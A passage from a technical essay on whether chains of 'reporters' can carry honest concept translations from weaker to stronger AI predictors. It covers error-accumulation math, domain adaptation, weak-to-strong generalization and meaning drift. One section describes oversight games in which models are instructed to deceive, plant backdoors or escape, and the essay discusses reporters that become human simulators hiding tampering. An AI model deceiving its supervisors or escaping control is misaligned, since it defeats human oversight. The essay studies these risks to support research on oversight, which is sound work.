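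*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) introduces a stricter test for image classifiers. The test starts from random noise and adjusts it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. The connection between the two networks is then fitted on these artificial images and tested on real ones. If the second network depends on details that don't affect the first, it responds differently to the artificial images, and the fit is worse. The test revealed differences between networks that had looked compatible under ordinary stitching. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial images are less similar to standard ones than earlier work had suggested.

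A builder could also apply the same idea in reverse and search for inputs that the old predictor represents alike but the new predictor represents differently. These inputs would show where the new predictor makes distinctions that the old one didn't, which is where the old reporter is most likely to miss something. The builder would still have to find out what those distinctions mean.

### Only concepts that people can label

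Researchers can score a probe or steering vector moved between models only if they know the right result, so these experiments use true and false answers to known questions, positive and negative reviews, the language of a response, or a refusal that another model can recognise. The smaller model must also have the concept, because researchers locate it there first. The experiments therefore test knowledge that people and both models share, while a chain has to carry the concept to cases that only the stronger predictor understands.

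An average score can hide a complete failure on those cases. Suppose both models can tell whether each of 700 statements is true, and only the larger one can tell for another 100. A moved probe that is right on about 95% of the shared statements and guesses on the others gets about $665 + 50 = 715$ of the 800 right, or 89%. A probe that was 89% accurate on both groups would get the same overall score, but only this second probe would be useful to a chain. Researchers could compare accuracy on the two groups today, using questions whose answers they know and the smaller model doesn't.

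Two of the experiments come closer to the cases that matter. Sadeghi and Becker asked each of their models 4,000 factual questions, sampled several answers, and labelled each question by whether any of that model's answers was correct. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer, yet a probe moved from one model to another kept 89–96% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. This is encouraging because the correct label depends on what the target model can do. But the models had declined to answer 68–92% of the questions for which they produced no correct answer, and a probe that detected only how obscure a question was might have carried over just as well.

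Vitenko's second experiment is less encouraging. Vitenko mapped the larger models' states into the small model's space, where the 1.7B model's natural language autoencoder described them. Vitenko then examined about 960 points in reasoning traces where the small model and a larger one had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt about it. If the descriptions captured what was specific to the larger model, they should have differed in the same direction. They did, but the correlation was only 0.09–0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07–0.12 for the 30B model. The autoencoder may explain part of this weakness, since it reconstructed even the small model's own states poorly on reasoning text. Still, the descriptions mostly contained information about the shared text that a person could have learned by reading it.

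## How errors add up and how many steps are best

Each of these transfer experiments crosses only one gap between models, but a chain crosses many, so even a small loss at each step matters. Suppose each step keeps 99% of the translations that were still correct, and its mistakes are independent of those at earlier steps. After $n$ steps, a fraction $0.99^n$ of the translations is still correct. A millionfold increase in compute takes 20 steps if compute doubles each time, which leaves 82% correct, but 145 steps if compute grows 10% each time, which leaves only 23%. To keep 90% over 145 steps, each step could lose only about one translation in 1,400.

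### When mistakes are not independent

Real losses probably wouldn't spread so evenly. Suppose 5% of the translations are fragile and each step breaks a fifth of the fragile ones that still work, while the other 95% never break. The first step loses 1% of all translations, as before. After 20 steps the reporter still has 95% of them, much better than 82%, but nearly all the fragile ones are gone. In the SmartVault, these would probably include the translations about unusual tampering.

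Many translations can also fail at the same step, for instance because training replaces the whole translator with a human simulator. If each step has a 1% chance of this, a 20-step chain has an 82% chance of keeping every translation and an 18% chance of losing them all. On average, 82% of translations still survive, but someone who builds only one chain risks losing all of them.

Later steps can also make old mistakes worse or repair them. Let $a_k$ be the share of wrong translations after step $k$, $e$ the share that each step newly breaks, and $r$ the factor by which a step multiplies the existing mistakes:

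$$a_{k+1} = r\,a_k + e.$$

With $e = 1\%$ and no mistakes at the start, the share of wrong translations develops like this:

| Effect of a step on old mistakes | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 145 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a fifth of them ($r = 0.8$) | 3.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Leaves them alone ($r = 1$) | 5.0% | 20% | All |
| Adds a tenth to them ($r = 1.1$) | 6.1% | 57% | All |

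(The middle row gives 20% after 20 steps instead of 18% because adding the steps' error rates counts a translation twice if two steps break it.) After five steps, the three chains are within three percentage points of each other, so a builder who can check only the first few reporters would have trouble telling a chain whose errors will level off from one whose errors are about to grow rapidly.

Mistakes can grow because translations depend on one another. If a reporter has the wrong boundary for "the room", a later update that builds "the thief is in the room" on it will be wrong too. The mixed reporter is a more extreme case, since one bad step makes every later switch to simulation easier.

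The simplest edit can also remove an old mistake if the new predictor represents a concept more cleanly than the old one did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests, relatedly, that a model can do better than the model that taught it because the two have learned different things. A student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher that is 70% accurate. If this explanation is right, it counts against very short steps, because neighbouring predictors have learned nearly the same things and a new reporter would have little basis for correcting the old one.

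### A formula for the best number of steps

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the length of a step and the number of steps trade off.

Let $L$ be the total gap between the first predictor and the last, measured in doublings of compute, and split it into $n$ equal steps. Each step adds an error of

$$e_0 + c\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^p.$$

The first part, $e_0$, is the error that a step adds however short it is, for instance because the builder has a limited number of labels. The second part grows with the length of the step, and the exponent $p$ sets how fast. If later steps neither repair mistakes nor make them worse, the total is

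$$E(n) = n e_0 + c L^p n^{1-p}.$$

The first term always rises with the number of steps. The second falls only if $p$ is greater than 1. In that case, setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of steps:

$$e_0 - (p-1)\,c L^p n^{-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^* = L\left(\frac{(p-1)\,c}{e_0}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $L = 20$ doublings, $c = 0.01$, $e_0 = 0.0025$ and $p = 2$, the best number of steps is 40, each covering half a doubling.

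| Steps | Total error if $p = 2$ | Total error if $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.225 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 160 | 0.425 | 0.60 |

An error share can't exceed 1, so the formula doesn't narrow the range of possible errors for a single jump with $p = 2$. The jump might work or fail completely.

The columns differ because halving a step has a different effect in each. With $p = 2$, each half adds a quarter of the original step's gap-related error, so the two halves together add half of it. With $p = 1$, the two halves together add as much gap-related error as the original step, and the chain also incurs $e_0$ twice. A chain therefore helps only if shortening the steps reduces the error per step faster than it increases the number of steps.

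With $p = 2$, a chain four times too long has the same total error as one four times too short, but takes more compute. Even with the best number of steps, the total error is $2L\sqrt{e_0 c}$, which grows in proportion to the distance $L$. In this example, it is 0.01 per doubling. Halving the total error would require cutting $e_0$ to a quarter of its value and taking 80 steps.

Nobody knows what $p$ would be for reporters. The small-gap argument implies something like a very large $p$, since an update that is easier than a switch to simulation causes no switch. The new mode in the Game of Life is close to the opposite extreme, because dividing that step further doesn't shorten the new translation. A real chain might well contain many steps of the first kind and a few of the second, in which case an average $p$ would hide the steps that decide the outcome.

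### Classifiers that follow a shifting dataset

Researchers in gradual domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning, have proved theorems about a similar problem. A classifier learns from labelled data, and then the data slowly change, with no new labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier to sort yearbook photographs of American high school students by gender. The labelled photographs were from 1905 to 1935, and the final test was on photographs from 1969 to 1973.

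In gradual self-training, the current classifier labels the next dataset in the sequence, and a new classifier trains on those labels, some of which are wrong. The new classifier then labels the dataset after that, and so on. Kumar and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on the photographs, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on artificial data drawn from bell curves.

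| Method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Direct jump to the final dataset | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| All unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Step by step | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On the rotated digits, the step-by-step method was 55 percentage points more accurate than the direct jump. Training on all the unlabelled data at once used the same intermediate images but gained only 5 points, so most of the benefit came from taking them in order.

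The kind of intermediate data also matters. In another experiment, the intermediate datasets mixed nearly upright digits with digits rotated 55 to 60 degrees, with none in between, and the share of rotated digits rose gradually from one dataset to the next. Step-by-step training reached 33.5%, about the same as the direct jump. These datasets closely resemble the predictor that averages an object-based forecast with a cell-based one. In both cases, the mixture can change arbitrarily slowly, but each individual example still requires the full jump.

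#### From exponential to linear bounds

Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound on how fast errors can grow. They assume that at every step some simple classifier, which may differ from step to step, separates nearly all the data with a margin, meaning some distance between its boundary and the examples. They also assume that the proportion of each class stays the same, and that no example moves further in one step than the margin. Let $\rho$ be the largest movement, $1/R$ the margin and $m$ the number of unlabelled examples at each step. After $n$ steps, apart from a logarithmic factor,

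$$\text{loss}_n \le \left(\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\right)^{n+1}\left(\text{loss}_0 + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)\right).$$

The factor in the first bracket is at least 2, however small the shift. With an initial loss of 1% and unlimited data, the bound passes 100% at the sixth step. A better proof couldn't remove the exponential growth under these assumptions, because on some sequences of datasets the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches one half. A direct jump can do even worse, getting every example wrong when the final dataset is only two small steps away.

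Under stronger assumptions, errors do not build up. Gradual self-training finds the best possible classifier at every step if each class is a round bell curve, the shifts are small, the first classifier is close to the best one and unlabelled data are unlimited. The boundary can be found from the unlabelled data because few examples lie between the two clusters. But some bad classifiers also fit these data well, so the method must search only near the previous classifier. The same reasoning supports penalising distance from the old reporter in a chain. The proof shows that staying close can work, provided that the honest answer fits best among those nearby.

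Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly. They no longer need the shift to be smaller than the margin. Instead, they assume that a small change in an example can't change the classifier's output or its loss abruptly, and that the examples and the complexity of the classifier are bounded. If $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighbouring datasets,

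$$\text{error}_n \le \text{error}_0 + O\!\left(n\Delta + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\right).$$

The tilde means the last term leaves out logarithmic factors. $n\Delta$ is the length of the whole path from the first dataset to the last, and $n/\sqrt{m}$ is the error from limited data at each step. The last term shrinks as the chain gets longer because a longer chain uses more data in total.

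This is a large improvement over a bound that becomes useless after six steps, but it's weak evidence that many small steps are better than one. If the total distance is fixed, cutting it into more steps leaves $n\Delta$ unchanged, which corresponds to $p = 1$ in the earlier formula. The best number of steps then depends on the other two terms. Their sum would be lowest at a single step if all the hidden constants were 1, but at about 14 steps if the constant in the last term were 100 instead.

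The linear bound doesn't show that adapting helps, either. It rests on a lemma that limits how much the loss of any fixed classifier can change between two datasets, in proportion to the distance between them. Applying this lemma directly to the first and last datasets gives the classifier that never adapts a guarantee of the same form, without the extra $n/\sqrt{m}$. Yet that classifier was only 32% accurate on the rotated digits, so these guarantees must be too loose to explain the experiments.

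The experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence that an intermediate number of steps is best. On four datasets, including the rotated digits and the yearbook photographs, the error on the final data first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps. The best number also depended on how much data each step had.

Based on the theory, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) recommends that a builder who can choose the intermediate datasets keep them as close as possible to the shortest path between the first and the last. A training run may not follow the shortest path. The language models that acquired grammatical features early and relied on others by the end took a somewhat indirect one, and a reporter that followed every checkpoint would have had to learn translations and later discard them.

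#### How far this applies to reporters

A reporter that moves from one checkpoint to the next is in a similar position to these classifiers, because the predictor's new states look like slightly shifted versions of the old ones. The reporter's task is easier in one way. Each rotated digit appeared at only one angle, so the classifier had to label images that had already shifted. The builder of a chain can run both checkpoints on the same footage and use the old reporter's answer from the old state as the label for the new state. The shift itself then causes no labelling errors, although the old reporter's errors still carry over.

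The assumption about simple classifiers is much harder to meet. The exponential bound requires a good classifier of limited complexity at every step. For a reporter, this would mean that an honest translation always exists within a fixed complexity limit. In the Alignment Research Center's worst case, this assumption fails because translations become longer as predictors improve. The theorems also measure error on the whole dataset, so a reporter could have low error by being right on ordinary footage, even if it were wrong on the few cases of tampering.

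### Chains of language models

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested chains of language models as part of a larger study at OpenAI. A weak model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, and a stronger model trains on the weak model's labels. The question is how much of the stronger model's ability comes out. They measure this as the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

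$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% when trained on correct labels, then a strong model that scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels recovers half the gap. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. In the chains, a somewhat larger model was trained on the weak model's labels, a third model on the second's labels, and the largest on the third's.

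| Task | Direct transfer as the gap widens | Effect of two intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Recovers a smaller share | Clear improvement, especially for the largest models |
| Classifying text (22 datasets) | Recovers a larger share | Small improvement |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Recovers a roughly constant share, usually about 10% | None |

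The experiments on text and preferences were preliminary, but the pattern is consistent with the formula. On chess puzzles, short steps lost disproportionately little. Some short steps recovered more than 40% of the gap, while the longest recovered almost nothing. On the other tasks, long steps did no worse than short ones by this measure, so dividing them had little benefit.

These chains passed only labels from each model to the next, so a strong model could learn to predict the weak model's mistakes, and to some extent this happened. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the two was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which suggests that a student can correct more mistakes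 when the gap is wide. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the labels. On the text tasks with the widest gap, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, without any intermediate models.

They give a reason not to rely on this tendency not to copy mistakes. Their strong models may have lacked features that made a small model's mistakes easy to predict. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, so human mistakes could be much easier to copy.

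#### Filtering the labels

Another option is to remove likely mistakes before passing the labels on. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to read the weak model's internal state and estimate whether its answer is correct. Only the answers with the highest estimates go on to the next model. On chess puzzles, with models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, direct transfer scored 38.1%, a plain chain 39.1%, and a chain with filtered labels 48.2%.

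The intermediate models added only one percentage point until the builder also reduced the number of mistakes each step passed on. In the formula, the filter improves each step but doesn't change the number of steps.

The filter is itself a kind of reporter, since it reads a model's state and predicts whether an answer is right. Like other reporters, it has to learn from cases where someone knows the answer. For the chess puzzles, these cases came from the same collection as the puzzles it later judged, and 95% of the labels it kept were correct. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, called OMNI-MATH, only 69% were correct. The stronger models still got about nine-tenths of the benefit of correct labels. But the filter became less reliable when they used it on a different type of task, such as going from multiple-choice questions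 to chess. Filtering answers about tampering that nobody recognises would require it to generalise at least as far.

#### When an accurate teacher is a worse teacher

The least favourable result for chains comes from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A small model first learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with correct answers. A larger model then wrote its own solutions, and the small one scored every token (a word or part of a word) by how likely it was to write that token itself. These scores give more information than one label per problem, but the method still evaluates outputs rather than translating internal states.

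In direct transfer, whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its best score was higher than the teacher's. With the smallest teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7%, compared with 87.3% for a teacher of its own size. Chains of up to four steps through intermediate sizes always did worse than direct transfer from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate than that teacher.

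The formula that Bao and colleagues fitted to their results helps to explain this. Let $G$ be the student's best accuracy, $G_T$ the teacher's accuracy, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ their sizes in billions of parameters. For a teacher no larger than its student,

$$1 - G \approx 0.97\, N_S^{-0.30}\, N_T^{0.27}\, (1 - G_T)^{0.95}.$$

A more accurate teacher lowers the student's error, but a larger teacher with the same accuracy raises it. A model of size $N$ placed between the first teacher and the last student therefore has two effects. Its size makes it more accurate, which multiplies the last student's error by $N^{-0.30 \times 0.95} = N^{-0.285}$, but being a larger teacher multiplies that error by $N^{0.27}$. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a factor of $N^{-0.015}$, which reduces the error by less than 2% for an intermediate model with 3 billion parameters. The fit includes some of the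 chains, so it isn't independent evidence, and each result comes from a single run.

If something similar holds for reporters, then the accuracy of $R_k$ on questions people can check is weak evidence of how well it will teach $R_{k+1}$. A builder might test the reporter at each step, see better scores every time, and still end up with a worse final reporter than a direct transfer would have given.

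The scores are also the best that each student reached during training, and finding that point requires correct answers. After their peak, some students became less accurate while the teacher's scores for their work kept rising. The decline was clearest with the smallest teachers. Burns and colleagues found that using correct answers to choose when to stop would have raised the share recovered on text tasks by about 15 percentage points. On questions that nobody can check, a builder couldn't tell when a student had peaked, so every step of the chain would risk training past that point.

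#### Evidence from shrinking models

Knowledge distillation research has also used chains, but in the opposite direction, from large models to small ones. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) trained image classifiers with 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 layers, where smaller ones could learn from larger ones. The two smallest did best when the chain included every intermediate size. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) found that longer chains weren't always better, because errors pass from one model to the next and accumulate.

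To fix this, the 2020 paper had each model learn from all the larger ones at once, which reduced the share of errors that neighbouring models had in common. A chain of reporters could do the same, with each new reporter trained on answers from several earlier ones as well as on the human labels. This would help against mistakes that only one reporter makes, but not against mistakes that began with $R_1$ and survived every step, because all the earlier reporters would agree on them.

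### How many levels of oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the best number of steps for a related scheme, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one that may be trying to deceive it. If the supervision succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. Each step passes on trust in a whole model rather than labels or a translation.

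They treat each step as a game and rate both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. If the supervisor has a rating of $E_G$ and the other model $E_H$, the supervisor wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The whole scheme succeeds only if the supervisor wins every game, so the chance of success is the product of these probabilities.

The best number of steps depends mainly on who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. Suppose that skill at the game rises one for one with general ability on both sides, and let $q$ be the odds against the supervisor in an equal match. If $D$ is the total gap in Elo points, the odds against the supervisor at each of $n$ steps are $q \cdot 10^{D/(400n)}$. When $q$ is small, the chance of failing somewhere is about

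$$n\,q \cdot 10^{D/(400n)},$$

which is lowest at $n = D \ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. Say the supervisor loses only one equal match in about a thousand and the total gap is 2,000 points. A single step then succeeds about 1% of the time, while twelve steps together succeed about 97% of the time.

With an even match ($q = 1$), dividing the gap no longer helps. For a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case and in the limit where the game is very hard for the supervisor. Adding levels therefore can't fix a kind of supervision that already fails between equals. For a chain of reporters, the corresponding test is whether an honest reporter reliably stays honest when the next predictor is barely stronger.

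They then estimated the actual odds by having language models play four games. At a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
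| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally get worse for even stronger models.

These results come from single games, not complete chains. The models were instructed to deceive, and the calculation multiplies the results as if the steps were independent. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make the errors larger or smaller. One danger is that a deceptive model that wins one game becomes the trusted supervisor for the next.

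### Testing a chain that passes on translations

These experiments pass on moves, class labels, token scores, or trust in a whole model. To test a chain of reporters, researchers would have to pass on something that reads internal states, such as the probes they have already moved between pairs of models.

Chaining more of those transfers wouldn't be enough by itself, because an affine map followed by another is still affine. If researchers fit all the maps by least squares on the same text, the direct map from the largest model to the smallest already has the lowest average squared error of any affine map. Going through three intermediate models can match that error but not improve on it. An intermediate model can help only if researchers do something else at that step, such as retraining the probe on labels, using a map that isn't affine, or editing the old reporter under a penalty for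 changing it.

The losses in existing transfers also show how much that extra work would have to achieve. Keeping 85% of the above-chance score is within the range that Sadeghi and Becker found for single moves. If five moves in a row each kept that share and the losses were independent, only 44% would be left, and a probe that started with an AUROC of 0.97 would end at about 0.71. Sadeghi and Becker's models came from different families, so moves between neighbouring sizes within one family, or between neighbouring checkpoints, might lose much less.

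A useful experiment would start with a family of at least four models and a probe that works well on the smallest. Researchers would carry the probe to the largest model in one jump and, separately, in three steps, adjusting it at each step. They would score both versions on questions that the largest model can answer and the smallest can't. Using checkpoints would allow many more steps between the same two endpoints. Measuring the error added by a single step at several step lengths would give a first estimate of $p$ and $e_0$. The score would count only wrong answers, so it would miss any change in a concept's meaning that doesn't cause a wrong answer on the test questions.

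## How the meaning of a concept can shift along the chain

If a reporter answers "yes, it's the same chair" after the chair has been replaced, it may have made an ordinary mistake, or its concept of "the same chair" may have changed. In the first case, its translation still tracks whether anyone replaced the chair, but got this case wrong. In the second, the translation tracks something else, such as whether the chair looks the same, and reports that accurately. A single answer isn't enough to tell which has happened. Ordinary mistakes should become rarer as the predictor improves, while a changed concept will keep producing wrong answers wherever it differs from the original.

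Meaning drift is a change of this kind that builds up over several steps, even if no single step reveals it.

### When a change is a refinement

Sometimes a translation has to change because the human concept was poor. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because people use the word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If a terrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, people might still blame miasma, but the reporter shouldn't, because the poisoner only reproduced the pattern.

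Translating "miasma" as an airborne virus is therefore a refinement. Translating it as "several people from one gathering fell ill" would fit people's judgements even better but would hide the poisoning. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a failure on miasma as a counterexample, because the human idea is too vague to give a clear right answer.

They care most about why things look normal. In the ordinary explanation, the camera works and the people it shows are living their lives. But the same footage could also show actors, automata, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny machines. In those cases, things look normal only because somebody did extra work to make them look that way. On this view, a change in a concept is harmful if the owner can no longer learn from the reporter whether the ordinary explanation is true.

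This helps even when the concept itself has no clear answer. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, people may disagree about whether it's still the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is false either way. It may also be unclear whether something an AI assembled from atoms counts as a strawberry, but one can ask where it came from, and where that came from, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A builder could use such histories as a fixed point for later translations. But the reporter also has to translate "happened" and "came from", and those translations pass through the chain too.

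### One concept through four predictors

Each change in the following invented chain is easy to defend. $M_1$ represents a chair as a single solid object, and $R_1$ classifies the chair as the same if the object is the same. If the owner fits a new leg, $M_1$ represents the result as a new object, so $R_1$ classifies it as a different chair. People would label that as an error. $M_2$ tracks parts, and $R_2$ fixes the error by requiring only that half the original parts remain.

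$M_3$ forecasts over decades. In that time a family may repair a chair until no original part is left, and many people would still call it the same chair. $R_3$ therefore requires only that most parts carry over from each moment to the next. $M_4$ represents matter as changing fields, in which no parts persist, so $R_4$ uses the closest equivalent, which is that the field pattern nearly matches the pattern in the same place a tenth of a second earlier.

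| Is it the same chair if... | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ | $R_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the owner replaces one leg? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a family replaces every part over thirty years? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| a thief replaces every part within a minute? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| a machine swaps the whole chair in a twentieth of a second? | No | No | No | Yes |

The change that let $R_3$ accept the family's repairs also made it accept the thief's. $R_4$'s report now means little more than "the chair looks the same." A human simulator would give much the same report, although no step replaced the translator with a simulator.

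Human labels may not prevent this. If people labelled only untouched chairs, chairs with one new leg, and clumsy thefts in which the chair visibly disappears for a while, $R_2$, $R_3$ and $R_4$ would all answer every case correctly.

### What repeated learning converges to

Research on how languages change offers a mathematical model of drift. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain in which each learner sees only examples that the previous learner produced. All learners start with the same prior $P(h)$, a probability for each hypothesis $h$ about the language, and they know how speakers of each language produce examples. After seeing examples $d$, a learner computes

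$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

and picks a hypothesis at random with these probabilities. The learner then produces examples for the next one.

If the probabilities of the hypotheses at one point in the chain equal the prior, they still equal it one learner later:

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

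The chain converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as it can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't just cycle between them. Intuitively, this is because the prior influences every learner, while the first language influences the chain only once.

Griffiths and Kalish work through an example with two languages, and their numbers also apply to two meanings of "the same chair". Suppose the chain starts with "nobody replaced it", and the other meaning is "it looks the same". The meanings agree on half of all cases, learners mislabel 5% of the examples they produce, and each learner sees one example. "It looks the same" has a prior probability of 60%.

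| Example the next learner sees | Chance of seeing it | Chance of then picking "it looks the same" |
|---|---|---|
| Fits both meanings equally well | 50% | 60% |
| Correctly favours "nobody replaced it" | 47.5% | 7% |
| Wrongly favours "it looks the same" | 2.5% | 97% |

Altogether, the next learner switches to "it looks the same" with probability 36% and keeps the original meaning, "nobody replaced it", with probability 64%. The chance that a learner holds the original meaning falls to 50% after two steps and 41% after five, close to its prior probability of 40%. If the chain had started with "it looks the same", a learner five steps later would also have about a 40% chance of holding "nobody replaced it".

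Better data slow this drift considerably. With ten examples per learner and no mislabelling, a learner falls back on the prior only if all ten fit both meanings, which happens one time in 1,024. The chain then still has the original meaning after 145 steps with probability 92%. But if the two meanings agree on every example, the original meaning has no influence after a single step. The speed of drift thus depends on whether reporters pass on any answers that distinguish the meanings, and also on how many details the concept has. According to an analysis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, convergence takes on the order of $n \log n$ generations for $n$ yes/no details.

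Showing every learner the same human labels wouldn't necessarily help. The proof still works with the posterior given those labels in place of the prior. The labels rule out meanings that conflict with them, but two meanings that fit them equally well keep their original odds relative to each other.

A chain of reporters comes closest to this model if the builder trains each one from scratch on the previous reporter's answers, with the same preferences among concepts every time. Even then, training normally selects the reporter with the best score instead of picking one at random. Minimising error plus a complexity penalty is much like choosing the most probable hypothesis under a prior that favours simple ones. Griffiths and Kalish show that choosing this way can exaggerate the prior. With the numbers above, the chain ends up with "it looks the same" about 95% of the time for any prior between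 50% and 95%, so a slight preference can decide almost the whole outcome.

The theorem assumes that all the reporters share a prior, so it doesn't apply when each reporter is made by editing the old one under a penalty for change. Each reporter's prior then depends on the reporter before it, which leaves no fixed prior for the chain to converge to. Drift would probably be slower, but small changes could still add up if each step tends towards whatever the new predictor represents most compactly. In the chair example, every change made the concept easier to express in the next predictor's terms.

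### An honest reporter still has to choose an interpretation

Stopping a reporter from simulating people wouldn't determine what its words refer to. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which links each word to something in a domain of objects. If the domain is the predictor's internal variables and the sentences are the teacher's answers, training is a search for an interpretation that makes those answers true. A reporter can answer accurately under its interpretation and still have the wrong one, for example one that links "diamond" to the predictor's variable for the image of a diamond.

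Some wrong interpretations fit the labels by chance. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 yes/no variables unrelated to the question, and there are 20 labels as unpredictable as coin flips. Each variable has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels. But there are almost 500,000 pairs of variables, and ten ways to combine each pair into an answer that depends on both. On average, about five of these combinations would match every label by chance. Another 20 labels would almost certainly rule them out.

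More labels don't rule out an interpretation that systematically matches what the teacher would say. In an extreme case, the reporter works out the teacher's answer and then links words to variables so that the answer comes out true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, given enough objects, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter that did this would in effect be a human simulator. A translator between two human languages can check a phrase with people who speak both, but there are no such speakers to correct a misinterpretation of a predictor's variables.

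In a chain that passes on answers, the new reporter learns from the old one's answers, so mistakes in them can change the interpretation it learns. If $R_k$ misses well-hidden replacements, more of its answers are true if they mean "it looks the same" than if they mean "nobody replaced it". A penalty for changing the old reporter helps because a scrambled interpretation takes a lot of information to specify. The penalty protects less against a small change, such as reading the variable for the image instead of the one for the object.

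Checkpoints also provide evidence about meaning, because a builder could identify the variable for diamonds when it first forms, while the network is still simple enough to study, and follow it through the rest of training. Names partly work this way. "Neptune" refers to the planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. The method fails if the variable disappears or gradually comes to represent something else, so the builder has to keep checking what it responds to.

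### Whether easy cases contain enough information

There is also an argument that extending a concept repeatedly from easy cases would create information from nowhere. It assumes an algorithm that takes a suitable predictor and correct labels for a set of easy cases, and returns a reporter. This reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The builder adds the new cases to the easy set, trains another predictor and repeats the process. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

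The conclusion seems too good to be true, because some cases depend on what people value. Turning a diamond into its exact mirror image makes no difference, but a mirrored dog could look perfectly healthy and still starve because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. To extend "healthy" correctly, the reporter would need information that mirroring matters for dogs, although moving or rotating them doesn't. The easy cases didn't contain that information. By this argument, an algorithm with both guarantees probably can't exist, though nobody has proved this formally.

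One gap in the argument is that an endless series of improvements need not cover every case. An essay classifier could improve forever by learning each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text, without ever learning to judge a harder essay. To close this gap, the algorithm would have to guarantee that each round solves some fixed share of the remaining cases.

The argument also begins with questions with objective answers, but then relies on cases in which the concept is unclear. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases. As long as some good plans lead to a clear "yes", the owner can choose one of them. The remaining problem is to recognise where the concept becomes unclear, which is hard for the mirrored dog without knowing why people care about its health.

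A more basic objection is that repeating a calculation can't extract more than the original evidence contained. Defenders of the argument accept this, but reply that the easy cases might already contain enough evidence, and that the repeated steps would then only be a slow way to work out its consequences. The dispute is then about how much evidence the labels on those cases contain.

Each step in the chain adds information, because a stronger predictor learns more about the world from its observations. That information may show where the diamond is, but not what people would count as the diamond in a situation they've never considered. To judge that, the reporter has only the labels, whatever the predictor has learned about people, and the preferences built into training. The chain is therefore more likely to work for ordinary facts hidden from the camera than for cases where people would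 first have to decide what their words mean.

### Concepts that other models must contain

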